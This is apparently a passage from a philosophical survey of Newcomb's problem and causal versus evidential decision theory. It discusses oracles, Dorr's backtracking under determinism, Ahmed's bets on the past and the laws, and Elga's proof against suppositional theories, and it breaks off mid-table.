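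Gallow then replaces the predictor with an oracle. Santa has left one gift for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other contains coal. You have a sticker to put on either gift, and an oracle with news from the future tells you that the gift you put it on contains the toy. Putting the sticker on your own gift would be good news, but it wouldn't change what Santa gave you. Gallow says that causal decision theorists should again be indifferent about which gift gets the sticker. Christopher Hitchcock has proposed a theory that agrees with CDT about Lefty and Righty but requires you to put the sticker on your own gift. Gallow thinks that this confuses control over what you should believe with control over the gifts.

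The oracle's news matters differently if it is about something your choice does affect. Suppose you must flip either a black coin, which lands heads two times in three, or a white coin, which lands tails two times in three. If you flip the black coin, you win $90 on heads and lose $90 on tails. Nothing depends on how the white coin lands. The oracle tells you that the coin you flip will land tails. It seems obvious that you should flip the white one, but Gallow points out that you don't know that the black coin would land tails. If you are going to flip the white coin, the prophecy is about that coin, and flipping the black one would have been a good bet, worth $30 on average. If b is your credence that you will flip the black coin, then

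U(black) = 30 − 120b

U(white) = 0

CDT favours the black coin if b is below 0.25 and the white coin if it is above. Gallow thinks CDT is flawed because its advice changes with your expectations about yourself, but he argues that the same flaw appears with ordinary predictors, as in Death in Damascus. If the oracle instead says that a coin whose fall you don't influence will land tails, you can hold that result fixed and refuse to bet on heads.

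According to Bourne and Caddick Bourne, Huw Price argues that information from the future exposes a deep problem in CDT, while Nikk Effingham argues that in cases of time travel even a causal decision theorist should do what EDT recommends. Both arguments rely on the claim that causal dependence is sensitive to what we have reason to believe will happen. Bourne and Caddick Bourne reply that a two-boxer can coherently keep her view and her choice in these cases, though others may find the choice absurd.

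### The outlets at Newcomb University

Elga (2020), in *Newcomb University*, a short philosophical play, puts the brain-reader inside electrical outlets. As you approach an outlet, it scans your brain and predicts whether you will stick your finger in. Its program is fixed before you decide. The numbers here are added for illustration:

| | Outlet predicted a touch | Outlet predicted no touch |
|---|---|---|
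| You touch it | Painful shock (−10) | Pleasant melody (+1) |
| You don't touch it | Slightly worse shock (−11) | Nothing (0) |

Touching the outlet is better by 1 in both columns, so under CDT you should touch it. Professor Causey touches outlets all day and every one shocks him, and a visitor, Ms Neutra, thinks he is mad. Cats, children and first-year students mostly leave the outlets alone and come to no harm. As far as Causey knows, nobody has ever heard the melody or received the worse shock, and he doesn't expect anyone to soon.

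Causey's behaviour looks absurd even if the scanners merely have a very good record, and nobody in the play assumes that they are infallible or that brains are deterministic. Elga notes that a causal decision theorist can defend Causey by saying that the only outcomes typically available to someone like him are two kinds of shock, and he chooses the milder one.

The play then reverses the roles. Professor Evidentia, who follows EDT, wants Neutra to suffer as few shocks as possible. Last week a device scanned Evidentia's brain to predict whether she would shock Neutra today. That same week, it gave Neutra twenty shocks if it predicted that Evidentia wouldn't, and none if it predicted that she would. Evidentia crosses out the two outcomes in which the device is wrong, compares one shock with twenty, and picks up a stun gun. Neutra tries to tell Evidentia whether the device shocked her last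 week, but Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears.

Anyone who thinks we should ignore the outcomes in which a reliable predictor is wrong has to condemn Causey and approve of Evidentia. A two-boxer has to do the opposite. Neutra condemns both, but the professors point out that the two situations have the same structure and ask her what rule could justify that verdict. Elga agrees that the structure is the same and doesn't recommend looking for such a rule. He suspects that the details of the stories mislead us in at least one case, perhaps because we don't fully believe what the professors tell us about their devices.

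Doubt of this kind explains our reaction to Causey more easily than our reaction to Evidentia. Given the numbers in the table, under CDT he should leave an outlet alone if he thinks there is more than a 1 in 11 chance that it is ordinary. If Evidentia trusts the device completely whenever it is real, under EDT she should put down the gun only if she is more than 95% confident that it is just a smoke detector.

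## If the laws of nature are kept, must the brain scan change too?

Lewis keeps the past and lets a small miracle produce the other choice, whereas the critic of CDT would rather keep the laws and change the past. Keeping the laws need not lead to one-boxing, although a different past may seem to mean a different scan. Dorr rejects miracles and accepts that under determinism a different choice would have meant a different past all the way back, but he still defends two-boxing.

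### A glass of water for Frank

Suppose that the world is deterministic and that you didn't blink at noon. Dorr turns the puzzle about the extra blink into an argument from three plausible claims:

1. If you had blinked, the distant past would have been exactly the same.
2. If you had blinked, the actual laws of nature would still have been true.
3. Anything that follows from what would have been true if you had blinked would also have been true.

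Under determinism, these claims together imply that if you had blinked, you would not have blinked. That is absurd, since we can easily work out what would happen if someone knocked over a row of dominoes in a deterministic world. Dorr sees no good reason to give up claim 3, so he thinks the choice is between claim 1, about the past, and claim 2, about the laws. He gives up claim 1, while Lewis gives up claim 2.

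His main reason is a case about Frank, a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending L, a simple deterministic law. Nancy thinks that L has isolated exceptions, but L is true. The two hold a public debate, and nobody puts a glass of water on Frank's lectern. Suppose the distant past would have been the same whatever happened that evening. Then L would have been false if anything had gone differently, so Frank would have devoted his whole career to a mistake if someone had given him a glass of water.

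Dorr considers whether a defender of miracles could find an equally bizarre result for his own view. His example is Lavinia, who has devoted her career to the claim that the first million years of history, together with L, entail that no glass will stand on her lectern during a certain debate. On Dorr's view, putting a glass there would have made her wrong. But she staked her career on whether a glass would stand there, so it isn't very odd that her success depends on it. Nobody could hold the corresponding view stated in the language of physics, because it would have to specify the distances between particles to a preposterous number of decimal places. Deterministic laws, by contrast, are probably simple enough for people to argue about.

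Claim 1 also has strange effects on regret and choice. If Frank thinks his career would have been a mistake had he done anything else, he should be glad of every foolish thing he does. If he usually buys ten lottery tickets when he leaves the house, he will expect to buy them again, and by CDT he should buy them, since L would be false if he didn't. Nancy is worse off if Frank converts her, because she then believes L but wishes it were false. Her best option is always the one she is least confident of taking, so she can't settle on anything. Frank and Nancy care about something unusual, but their views on physics still shouldn't affect whether they buy lottery tickets.

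### How different would the past have been?

Lewis doubted that a deterministic world with laws like ours could differ only slightly from ours for long, because small differences soon grow. If he was right, a lawful world in which you blink might have a very different history, and many ordinary judgements would no longer hold. For example, we say that if John had forgotten breakfast today, it would have been the first time in months, which assumes that the past few months would have gone as they actually did.

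Dorr replies with some mathematics. Let F(t, p) be the state that the laws produce from state p after time t, and let d measure how dissimilar two states are. The deterministic theories that physicists take seriously are continuous. So for any initial state p, any finite time T and any tolerance ε, however small, every initial state p′ that is close enough to p satisfies

d(F(t, p′), F(t, p)) < ε for every t from 0 to T

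Therefore, if the past is finite, some lawful worlds stay as close to ours as we like for as long as we like.

We also need some of those worlds to contain the other choice, and the growth of small differences helps. Suppose a difference in your brain grows tenfold every second and must reach a certain size to change what you do. A difference that is 10⁻⁶⁰ of that size a minute before the choice would be too small for anyone to notice, but it would be large enough by the time you choose.

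Dorr compares this to roulette. Tiny differences in the initial conditions decide where the ball lands, so for every number on the wheel, there are lawful worlds that closely match ours until the spin and in which the ball lands on that number. He expects the same of brains, because scientists successfully model the firing of neurons as a chance process. He thinks any medically possible pattern of firing could occur within seconds in some lawful world that had closely matched ours until then. This expectation is based on a conjecture from statistical mechanics that, given the present large-scale state, the large-scale future is roughly independent, in probability, of the large-scale past. Nobody has proved the conjecture, but the success of the equations that rely on it is good evidence for it.

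Some suppositions need bigger changes. If a large comet had hit Washington yesterday, its path would have had to be different for weeks or perhaps years beforehand, and astronomers might have seen it coming. Dorr thinks we could still hold fixed what they observed, by supposing that freak arrangements of air molecules deflected the comet's light whenever they looked. We can even hold fixed the exact positions of particular atoms when a question calls for it, because so many other particles could have been different. So we can choose fairly freely what to hold fixed, as long as some history that obeys the laws contains all of it and the supposed event.

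The past then depends on what you do now, but Dorr denies that you cause it. He points out that Lewis's account has a similar feature, as when a bomb explodes and makes a flimsy building collapse. For the bomb to explode without the collapse, someone would have needed time to move the bomb or shore up the building. A late miracle could more easily prevent both the explosion and the collapse. So on Lewis's theory, if the building hadn't collapsed, the bomb wouldn't have exploded, even though the collapse didn't cause the explosion.

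### A scanner that misses something

The toy machine had no fine detail, so suppose we add a dial next to its switch, with 100 positions numbered 0 to 99. The machine follows its switch as before unless the dial is at 0, in which case it does the opposite. The scanner reads the switch and ignores the dial. If every combination of switch and dial is equally common, the scanner predicts correctly 99% of the time.

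| Switch | Dial | Opaque box | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 99 | Full | One box | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | 0 | Full | Both boxes | $1,001,000 |
| 0 | 1 to 99 | Empty | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| 0 | 0 | Empty | One box | $0 |

All four rows now obey the machine's rule.

Suppose the switch is at 0 and the dial is at 37. The machine takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Under the actual rule, it would have taken one box if the switch had been at 1 and the dial still at 37, and it would have found the million. It would also have taken one box if the dial had been at 0 and the switch still at 0, but it would have found nothing. Keeping the laws doesn't settle which of these pasts to imagine. Someone who follows Dorr can imagine a different dial setting, which nobody would notice, and leave the switch and the scan as they were. Two-boxing is then $1,000 better whatever the settings are.

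The critic can reply that the switch is more likely to be what differs, because 99% of the machines that take one box have it at 1. That is true, and it is a good reason to expect a million after one-boxing. But the 99% is the conditional probability from EDT's formula. The critic had hoped to argue from the laws of nature to one-boxing without assuming EDT, and he can't do that with an incomplete scan.

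In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow makes the same point about measurements of the early universe. If the laws are anything like ours, the microscopic past could have differed in a way that left every large-scale measurement unchanged but led you to choose differently.

An incomplete scan permits two-boxing but doesn't guarantee it, because Dorr doesn't always choose the history that stays close to ours for longest. Suppose Fred tells Mary on the phone that he would hug her if he were with her. A freak gust of wind could have carried him to her at the last moment without breaking a law of nature, but he would have arrived too bewildered to hug anyone. We should instead imagine that he travelled in the usual way, even though that history departs from the actual one sooner. A one-boxer could reply that people don't usually change their minds about Newcomb's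 problem through a freak firing of neurons either, and that the usual way might begin with a book they read last week, before the scan. But people also change their minds through ordinary second thoughts, and they have plenty of time for those in the day between the scan and the choice.

### A scanner that misses nothing

Now suppose the scanner also reads the dial, and fills the box only when the switch and dial together lead to one-boxing. With the switch at 0 and the dial at 37, the machine still takes both boxes and gets $1,000. It could lawfully have taken one box if either setting had been suitably different, but the scanner would have detected the difference and filled the box. So if we keep the laws, one-boxing would have brought $1,000,000. By the same reasoning, a machine that actually one-boxes would have found the opaque box empty if it had taken both. Read this way, Gibbard and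 Harper's formula recommends one-boxing.

The dispute depends on how much the scan records. If it leaves out something that affects the choice, a past consistent with the laws can produce the other choice with the same reading, but this is impossible if the scan records everything that settles the choice.

The predictor's reliability doesn't tell you which kind of scan you face. Replace the dial with one that has a million positions, only one of which reverses the choice, and a scanner that ignores it will be right 99.9999% of the time. It still leaves a lawful past with the same reading and the other choice. Suppose you keep the laws, follow Gibbard and Harper, and have credence c that the scan is complete. One-boxing is $999,000 better if it is and $1,000 worse if it isn't, so you should take one box when

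999,000c > 1,000(1 − c)

which means when c is greater than 0.001. For someone who reasons in this way, a 0.1% suspicion that the scan is complete is enough.

The brain state recorded by a real scan would be very unlikely to fix your choice by itself. Under determinism, the state of the whole world fixes your choice, but the objection from the past brain state requires your brain state alone to fix it. A noise or a draught could reach you after the scan and affect what you choose. Because influences can travel at the speed of light, a predictor working a day ahead would have to read everything within about 26 billion kilometres of you, more than four times the distance to Pluto. God would have no such difficulty. *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* argues that if one-boxing is right, this also vindicates people who say that God's knowledge depends counterfactually on the events he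 foreknows.

Dorr accepts dependence without causation in at least one case that involves no brain scan. Imagine a universe that began with perfect mirror symmetry, under laws that treat left and right alike, so that it stays symmetric forever. If you had waved, your mirror counterpart would have waved too, although neither of you affects the other. Suppose each of you gets a million if the other takes only one box. If we hold the symmetry and the laws fixed, your counterpart would have taken one box if you had, so according to a decision theory built on such counterfactuals, you should take one box.

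In *Decision, causality, and predetermination* (2023), Kment draws the line between EDT and CDT according to whether you think that facts you can't affect determine your act, regardless of whether anyone has read those facts. The position of the dial is such a fact. A machine that knows that its switch and dial together settle its choice would therefore seem to have reason to follow EDT even when the scanner ignores the dial. Two-boxers still have to answer Kment when the scan is incomplete.

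### Horgan and psychological coherence

Some one-boxers argue for backtracking without relying on the details of physics. Terence Horgan (1981) used Lewis's idea that we can rank worlds by similarity in more than one way. The backtracking ranking gives more weight to the predictor being right than to an exact match with our past. So in the closest world where you one-box, the predictor was right and the box is full. Horgan granted that the box's contents don't depend causally on your choice, but he thought another kind of dependence takes precedence when you are certain the prediction is right. A two-boxer can agree that this ranking exists and still ask why it should guide decisions.

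In *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) appeal to the idea behind their golf comparison, that a rational person's decisions fit with the rest of her mind over time. Suppose a committed one-boxer had taken both boxes. A last-instant miracle could have made her do it, but her choice would then have clashed with her psychological history and been irrational. They conclude that her psychology would have had to be different earlier. The predictor would have noticed, and she would have left with $1,000.

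They restrict the argument to the person the predictor interviewed. If a contestant falls ill just before the show and a friend takes her place, the friend should take both boxes. They also think the predictor's success must be more than luck, since a run of lucky guesses would be no reason to expect the next prediction to be right.

Viger and colleagues add a dilemma that they trace to Horgan. If the last-minute miracle leaves the prediction alone, the prediction is wrong, which contradicts the stipulation that the predictor succeeds. If the prediction changes too, the box is empty. But, as we saw, you can trust a predictor and still suppose, for the sake of comparison, that it was wrong. The machine with the unread dial shows how such an error could happen without breaking a law of nature.

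Viger and colleagues' comparison with a trap door is no more persuasive. In their game, the million is in the opaque box, but lifting the lid of the other box to take the $1,000 will, 99% of the time, trigger a mechanism that drops the million out of reach. They suspect that very few two-boxers would be tempted, and they think Newcomb's problem resembles this game more than two-boxers admit. But lifting the lid in this game causes the loss, so someone following CDT would also leave the $1,000.

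### Why would you have chosen differently?

In *Why would you do that?*, Schwarz raises a problem for anyone who wants the imagined choice to fit the chooser's motives. Suppose you are afraid of heights, so you decide to stay away from the edge of a cliff. If you had gone to the edge, would you have had different desires, or would a glitch in your brain have made you go?

If we imagine you going to the edge because your desires were different, we will also imagine you unafraid. You may well prefer standing at the edge without fear to staying away with it, and going would then be the right choice according to decision theory. This is the wrong result, because going to the edge won't cure your fear. Schwarz also describes Professor Procrastinate, who turns down a review because he knows that he would never finish it. If we suppose that he accepts out of a stronger sense of duty, we will also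 suppose that he finishes, and we will wrongly conclude that he should accept. More generally, people can choose badly, which would be impossible if every imagined choice had to maximise expected utility given the chooser's own beliefs and desires.

If we keep your desires as they are, you walk towards the cliff against every reason you have. You would probably turn round, puzzled and disturbed, and look for a doctor. That isn't what we want to evaluate either. A commenter suggested stipulating that you act for some reason, which keeps motivating you until you finish. Schwarz wondered what you would say if someone asked why you were going, when you had no reason to go.

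The glitch matters much less in Newcomb's problem. The outcome at the cliff depends on what you do next, but your winnings depend only on what is in the boxes and which of them you take, so taking them in bewilderment doesn't make you poorer. Changing your motives, however, can also change the scan, and it resembles the mistake of imagining yourself without your fear of heights. The one-boxer's best reply is that you already know you have that fear but don't know what the scanner found. This difference is real, but it concerns your evidence, and Viger and colleagues say they are not defending an evidence-based decision theory.

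### Does the dependence have to be causal?

If the scan is complete and we keep the laws, the contents of the box depend on your choice even though your choice doesn't cause them. Brian Hedden, who wanted to rename CDT "counterfactual decision theory", argues that decisions should be based on this kind of dependence rather than on causation. Suppose you want a window broken, and someone else's rock is already on its way to break it. If you throw a rock too, yours will knock the other aside and break the window. Your throw would cause the result you want, but it would also tire you, and the window will break anyway, so you have no reason to throw.

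Gallow agrees that you shouldn't throw, but he distinguishes causing an event from influencing whether it happens. Your throw would cause the window to break without influencing whether it breaks. He argues that the founders of CDT mostly had influence in mind, and that nearly all of them stated their theories in terms of counterfactuals. The window case therefore gives no reason to abandon CDT. It doesn't help the one-boxer either, because your choice between the boxes neither causes the scan nor influences it.

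Gallow thinks CDT has no third kind of dependence to take into account, because causal counterfactuals hold fixed whatever your choice doesn't influence. If he were persuaded that, on this reading, the initial conditions of the universe would have been different if you had chosen differently, he would conclude that you influence them. In fact, he denies both that they would have been different and that the laws would have failed. David Albert and Barry Loewer, who also keep the laws, are willing to say that we have some control over the microscopic past. If they are right, the critic of CDT may have to accept something like the backward causation that one-boxers usually reject.

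Dorr accepts that the past would have been different if you had acted differently, but denies that your act influences the past. Schwarz says in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* that he would certainly prefer this kind of CDT to EDT, but he doubts that it fits with what makes CDT attractive. With a complete scan, his worry is that the million would have been in the box if you had one-boxed, but not because you one-boxed. We couldn't praise you for getting it there, so it is unclear why one-boxing would have been a good thing to do.

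Dorr could answer that two-boxers themselves rely on counterfactuals when they say that, whatever is in the opaque box, they would get $1,000 more by taking both. He thinks this is reason enough to build decision theory on counterfactuals, even if causal independence doesn't always bring counterfactual independence. But on his own account, the two-boxers' claim is false when the scan is complete. Anyone who still finds it just as convincing in that case was probably relying all along on the fact that the choice doesn't influence what is in the box.

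Fischer tried to separate the two issues by claiming that a two-boxer can accept that the prediction would have been different and still use the dominance argument. Carlson (1998) argues in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem* that this defence fails. Fischer's later reply relied on the principle that you can do only what could follow the actual past. If the scan is incomplete, this principle is a reason to ignore histories in which the scan came out differently. But if determinism is true and we keep the laws, only one choice could follow the actual past, so a two-boxer who uses the principle has no alternative to compare it with.

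### What ordinary speech can settle

English allows either reading. Gallow thinks that, with a perfect predictor, many people can hear both "if you had one-boxed, you would have got the million" and "if you had one-boxed, you would have got nothing" as true. Dorr notices the same flexibility in talk about determinism. It sounds true that if you had blinked, history would have to have been different all the way back, and it also sounds true that a miracle would have to have occurred.

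As we saw, a two-boxer who faces a perfect predictor has to say that the predictor would have been wrong if she were to one-box. *Two-boxing is irrational* questions whether English subjunctives work like that.

Psychologists have run experiments on when people backtrack, but the results don't settle whether to take one box or both. If most people said that the scan would have been different, a two-boxer could reply that they were using the choice as evidence about the past. A one-boxer could likewise reply that people who said it would have been the same weren't answering the question that matters to the decision.

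Viger and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Dummett, who made a similar point with $10,000 in the opaque box. Dummett said that after taking only that box, he might be entitled to say he would have got $11,000 by taking both, but he thought this was only a remark about how we use counterfactuals. Before choosing, he said, he would be a fool to ignore the high probability that if he took both, he would get only $1,000. Dummett was arguing for one-boxing, but his point about usage applies equally to a one-boxer who relies on how natural it sounds to say that the scan would have been different.

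## What happens when the agent bets on the past or on the laws?

Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, devised cases with no predictor. The payoff depends directly on the past or on the laws of nature, and the agent needs only to believe in determinism, as many people do. A two-boxer therefore can't dismiss these cases by saying that the scan was incomplete, or that nobody would really trust such a predictor.

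### Ahmed's bet on the past

Ahmed (2010), in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, describes a choice between two bets on a proposition P. You must take one of them.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

P is the proposition that the past state of the world causes you to take Bet 2. You believe that you are free to take either bet and that the past determines which one you take.

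Under CDT you treat the past as outside your influence, so your credence in P, p, is the same for both bets.

U(Bet 1) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

U(Bet 2) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 is $9 better whatever p is, and it dominates Bet 2. But if you take Bet 1, you lose $1, because the past caused you to take it and so P is false. If you take Bet 2, P is true and you gain $1. A follower of CDT could therefore lose a dollar to a bookmaker every morning, knowing in advance that she would.

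She can defend herself as a two-boxer would. Weirich (2015) gives this defense in his review of Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Taking Bet 1 is evidence that P is false and that she will lose $1. But if P is false, she would have lost $10 by taking Bet 2.

A defender of CDT might instead ignore the two outcomes that determinism rules out. That leaves a choice between losing $1 and gaining $1, and CDT would seem to agree with everyone else. Ahmed replies that ignoring those outcomes means giving up CDT. Before you know what you will do, you give P some credence, and CDT requires you to use that credence when you evaluate Bet 1. The $10 prize therefore counts, even though no one ever collects it.

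The case doesn't need such lopsided payoffs. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* begins with a single bet you can accept or decline. You win $1 if the past and the laws determine that you accept, and lose $1 if they don't. Accepting looks like free money. But accepting is worth 2p − 1 dollars if you hold fixed p, your probability that the past and the laws determine that you accept. If you expect to decline, your p is low, so you will think you are right to decline.

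### Is it just Newcomb's problem again?

The bet has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, and Ahmed considers the objection that it therefore adds nothing. He answers that many thoughtful people two-box even when the predictor can't be wrong, but everyone he had asked about the bets, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. The causal decision theorists among them insisted that CDT didn't really recommend Bet 1. This was an informal poll, and at least one philosopher has since disagreed. Ahmed also thinks it is easy to dismiss a fantastic predictor as something only a "space cadet" (Richard Jeffrey's phrase) would believe in. But some of his best friends, he says, believe in both freedom and determinism, and a theory of choice should give them good advice.

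To strengthen the intuition, he redescribes the bets. Let N be the proposition that the actual laws have always held and will hold for the next five minutes. In all the worlds that matter to CDT on Lewis's account, Bet 1 loses $1 if N is true and wins $10 if N is false, while Bet 2 wins $1 if N is true and loses $10 if N is false. Taking Bet 1 then looks like betting against the laws of nature while being certain that they will hold.

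I think the redescription is less damaging than it looks. On Lewis's account, N isn't independent of your choice, because whichever bet you take, a miracle would have occurred if you had taken the other. Someone who takes Bet 1 is comparing losing $1 in a world that obeys the laws with losing $10 in a world that doesn't, not hoping for a miracle. This reply won't persuade a critic who thinks the second world shouldn't count, but two-boxers already give it about the boxes.

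Another reply is that your choice does influence the past. Peter Menzies and Huw Price have defended a theory on which causes are essentially means of controlling other things. On this theory, one event causes another if the correlation between them would survive a free agent's direct control of the first. Your bet would then be a cause of the ancient events that determined it, and CDT would recommend Bet 2. Ahmed objects that, if determinism is true, every human action would be a cause of each of its own determining causes. He doesn't think a theory with this consequence is about causation at all, though he tells readers who accept the consequence that they may draw that conclusion instead of his.

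Ahmed's own diagnosis compares CDT to a mistaken bet on tennis. An oracle tells you that Federer will win 95% of his future matches against Nadal, and that Nadal will win all of those on clay. If the next match is on clay, you should ignore the 95% and bet on Nadal. He thinks CDT in effect bets on Federer, because it ranks your options by how they do across a range of nearby worlds when only the actual world is relevant. But you take only one of the bets in the actual world, so to compare it with the other you have to consider a world that may not be actual, and the dispute is about which world that should be.

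### Betting on a miracle

Ahmed's bet on the laws is harder for CDT. In the abstract of his 2013 paper, *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample*, he claims that CDT violates the principles that motivated it in this case. Gallow gives a simple version, "Betting on a miracle", in which you are certain that the laws are deterministic and that nothing ever breaks them.

| | There is no miracle | There is a miracle |
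|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

You should obviously take bet a. Now suppose that you follow Gibbard and Harper's version of CDT and read its counterfactuals in Lewis's way.

1. Suppose you are going to take bet a. There is no miracle, so you will get $10.
2. If you had taken bet b instead, the past would have been the same until just before your choice, and a small miracle would have led you to take b. Bet b pays $11 if there is a miracle.
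3. Suppose you are going to take bet b. There is no miracle, so you will get $1.
4. If you had taken bet a instead, a small miracle would have led you to take a, and you would have got nothing.

Let c be your credence that you will take bet a. Then

U(a) = 10c + 0(1 − c) = 10c

U(b) = 11c + 1(1 − c) = 10c + 1

Bet b is always $1 better, so you take it and get $1, although you were certain that the other bet would pay $10.

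The causal decision theorist can't appeal to dominance here, because bet a is $9 better if there is no miracle and bet b is $11 better if there is one. If she held her opinion about miracles fixed, as she does her opinion about the opaque box, she would take bet a. Her choice doesn't cause a miracle, and on Lewis's account a different choice wouldn't have caused one either. Her theory gives bad advice because she holds the past fixed in her counterfactuals, and under determinism this forces her to let the laws vary.

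The problem arises even without certainty. Suppose you must affirm or deny a deterministic theory, L, and you care only about speaking the truth. You are 95% confident of L whatever you do, and if L is false, it would still be false had you given the other answer. The table shows the probability that each answer is true, according to CDT.

| | Affirm L | Deny L |
|---|---|---|
| You expect to affirm L | 0.95 | 1 |
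| You expect to deny L | 0 | 0.05 |

Denying L is better in both rows. If L is true and you affirm it, then if you had denied it, a miracle would have made L false and your denial would also have been true. Dorr, who discusses a similar case, points out that someone who foresees all this will still deny L. She expects to speak falsely and is disappointed, but she regards denial as the lesser evil. In the post *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz imagines her telling a colleague that she believes the theory but that it would have been false if she had affirmed it, an explanation unlikely to satisfy the colleague.

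### A different bet with the same name

Gallow also describes a case called "Betting on the past", but unlike Ahmed's bettor, who doesn't know what the past was like, Gallow's is certain that the laws are deterministic and that the initial conditions of the universe were exactly c.

| | The initial conditions were c | They were not c |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

You should again take bet a, and Lewis's counterfactuals now recommend it, because the initial conditions would have been c whichever bet you took. But if you hold the laws fixed and let the past differ, the counterfactuals recommend bet b. If you are going to take bet a, you will get $10, but if you had taken b, the universe would have begun differently and you would have got $11. If you are going to take b, you will get $1, but you would have got nothing by taking a. Bet b is $1 better either way, so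 you take it and again end up with $1 instead of $10.

| | Keep the past, allow a miracle | Keep the laws, change the past |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmed's bet on the past | Bet 1: lose $1 | Bet 2: win $1 |
| Gallow's "Betting on a miracle" | Bet b: win $1 | Bet a: win $10 |
| Gallow's "Betting on the past" | Bet a: win $10 | Bet b: win $1 |

Gallow's past case seems to require superhuman knowledge of how the universe began. Kment describes one that doesn't, with the same payoffs as Ahmed's. The bets are now on the proposition that the laws of nature, together with yesterday's actual state of the universe, necessitate that you take Bet 2. "Actual" refers to our world even when we describe an imagined one. If we keep the laws fixed, this proposition has the same truth value whichever bet you take, so Bet 1 is $9 better. But if you take it, you lose a dollar. Someone who says that the past, rather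 than the laws, would have been different can therefore answer Ahmed's cases but still faces very similar ones.

Schwarz also gives a harder case. Let P now say that the early universe, together with L, entails that you will lower your arm. Suppose you have strong evidence for both L and P. You can lower your arm to signal that both are true, or raise it to signal that they aren't both true. Schwarz thinks you should lower it. But raising your arm is logically incompatible with both being true. So on the supposition that you raise it, you are certain to signal something true, however the supposition works, and EDT also tells you to raise it. This case seems less clear to me than the others. If you did raise your arm, the signal would be correct, so it is hard to see what you would have done wrong.

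### Elga's proof

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) proves that no other way of supposing a choice can deal with all these cases if we accept two verdicts that appeal to most causal decision theorists.

He considers what he calls suppositional decision theories. To evaluate an option A, you suppose that you take it, which turns your credences P into new ones, Pᴬ. These must be ordinary probabilities and must give A a probability of 1. The value of A is the average desirability of the outcomes, weighted by the new credences:

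U(A) = Σₒ Pᴬ(o) × D(o)

In EDT, Pᴬ(o) is the conditional probability P(o | A). In Gibbard and Harper's theory, it is the probability of the counterfactual A □→ o. Lewis's version and many others also fit the pattern. A suppositional theory can use any method of supposing, but it must use the same one in every decision.

In Elga's first problem, D is the proposition that certain deterministic regularities are exceptionless laws, and you think D is more likely true than false. You can endorse D by raising your hand or deny it by not raising it. You care only about being right, which is worth 1. It seems obvious that you should endorse D.

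The other problem is a Newcomb problem without a predictor. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that you raise your hand now. The truth of H is worth a large amount, M, to you, and not raising your hand is worth a small amount, T. Your options and credences are the same as before.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your hand | M | 0 |
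| Don't raise it | M + T | T |

M is like the million dollars and T is like the thousand. You can't affect what the world was like in 1900, so by the two-boxer's reasoning you shouldn't raise your hand, however large M is and however small T is.

The proof needs a name for each probability that you assign when you suppose each option:

| | H and D | H but not D | D but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
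| Suppose you raise your hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Suppose you don't | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros follow from what H means. If H and D are both true, you raise your hand. If D is true and you raise your hand, the state of the world in 1900 must have led to your raising it under D, so H is true.

Endorsing D has an expected value of a, because you are then right only if D is true. Denying it has an expected value of d + f. Since you should endorse D,

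a > d + f

In the Newcomb problem, raising your hand is worth M(a + b), and not raising it is worth Md + T. If the second figure is to be larger for every positive M and T, even when M is a billion times T, then

a + b ≤ d

Putting the two together gives

d ≥ a + b ≥ a > d + f ≥ d

This would make d greater than itself, so no suppositional theory gives both verdicts.

The two-boxer's reasoning requires that H be no less likely if she keeps her hand down. But if H is true and she keeps her hand down, D must be false. So the more firmly she holds the past fixed, the more she has to doubt the laws, and the better it looks to deny them. The proof uses neither miracles nor similarity between worlds, so a better account of either won't remove the conflict.

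EDT is also a suppositional theory, but it avoids the conflict by telling you to raise your hand in the Newcomb problem. Elga says that each of the three assumptions can reasonably be rejected: that you should endorse D, that you should two-box, and that the right theory is suppositional. As a causal decision theorist, he wishes he didn't have to choose. Philosophers who accept both problems have proposed several revisions of CDT that give up one of these assumptions, but others would rather reject the problems.

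### Are these genuine decisions?

In a 2016 review of Ahmed's book, James Joyce argued that causal dominance reasoning doesn't apply to the bet on the past. Others often report him as saying that such cases aren't genuine decisions, but Elga describes Joyce's view as more nuanced and says Joyce's target was "genuine Newcomb problems". According to McNamara, Joyce has also said that someone can be certain of determinism and still see herself as free. Joyce thinks the difficulty is specific to some of these problems.

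The argument concerns the states in a decision table. A state should leave all your options open, because otherwise you can't ask how each option would turn out in it. In Elga's problems, the natural states combine a claim about the past with a claim about the laws. But if H and D are both true, you can't keep your hand down, so the table lacks an outcome that dominance reasoning needs.

Joyce considered only one way of dividing up the states. Elga shows that trying others is unlikely to help. Suppose that both H and D keep their present probabilities whichever option you suppose, as CDT seems to require for facts that you can't affect. In the notation of the proof, d = a + b and e = a. Since d, e and f must add up to 1,

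2a + b + f = 1

So a can't be more than ½. But a is also your credence in D, which the story says is greater than ½.

This supports Joyce's suspicion that something is wrong with the problems, but Elga notes that it could equally be a reason to abandon suppositional theories. It also raises a problem for two-boxers. The toy machine with one switch was certain of its own rule, and the state "the switch is at 1 and the machine obeys its rule" rules out taking both boxes. If a state that settles the choice disqualifies Ahmed's bets, it seems to disqualify the machine's choice too. A causal decision theorist could then no longer use dominance to argue that the machine should take both boxes.

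Ahmed answers a broader form of the reply, that nobody whose choice is determined is free in the way CDT requires. He says decision theory is supposed to apply to the decisions we actually face, whether or not they are free in some demanding sense. If the reply is right, CDT, unlike EDT, applies only to undetermined choices, so any evidence physicists find for determinism is evidence that CDT doesn't apply to us.

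He also replaces the deterministic laws with chancy ones. Let Q describe some state of the distant past, and suppose the laws make Q 80% likely if you take Bet 2 and 20% likely if you take Bet 1.

| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
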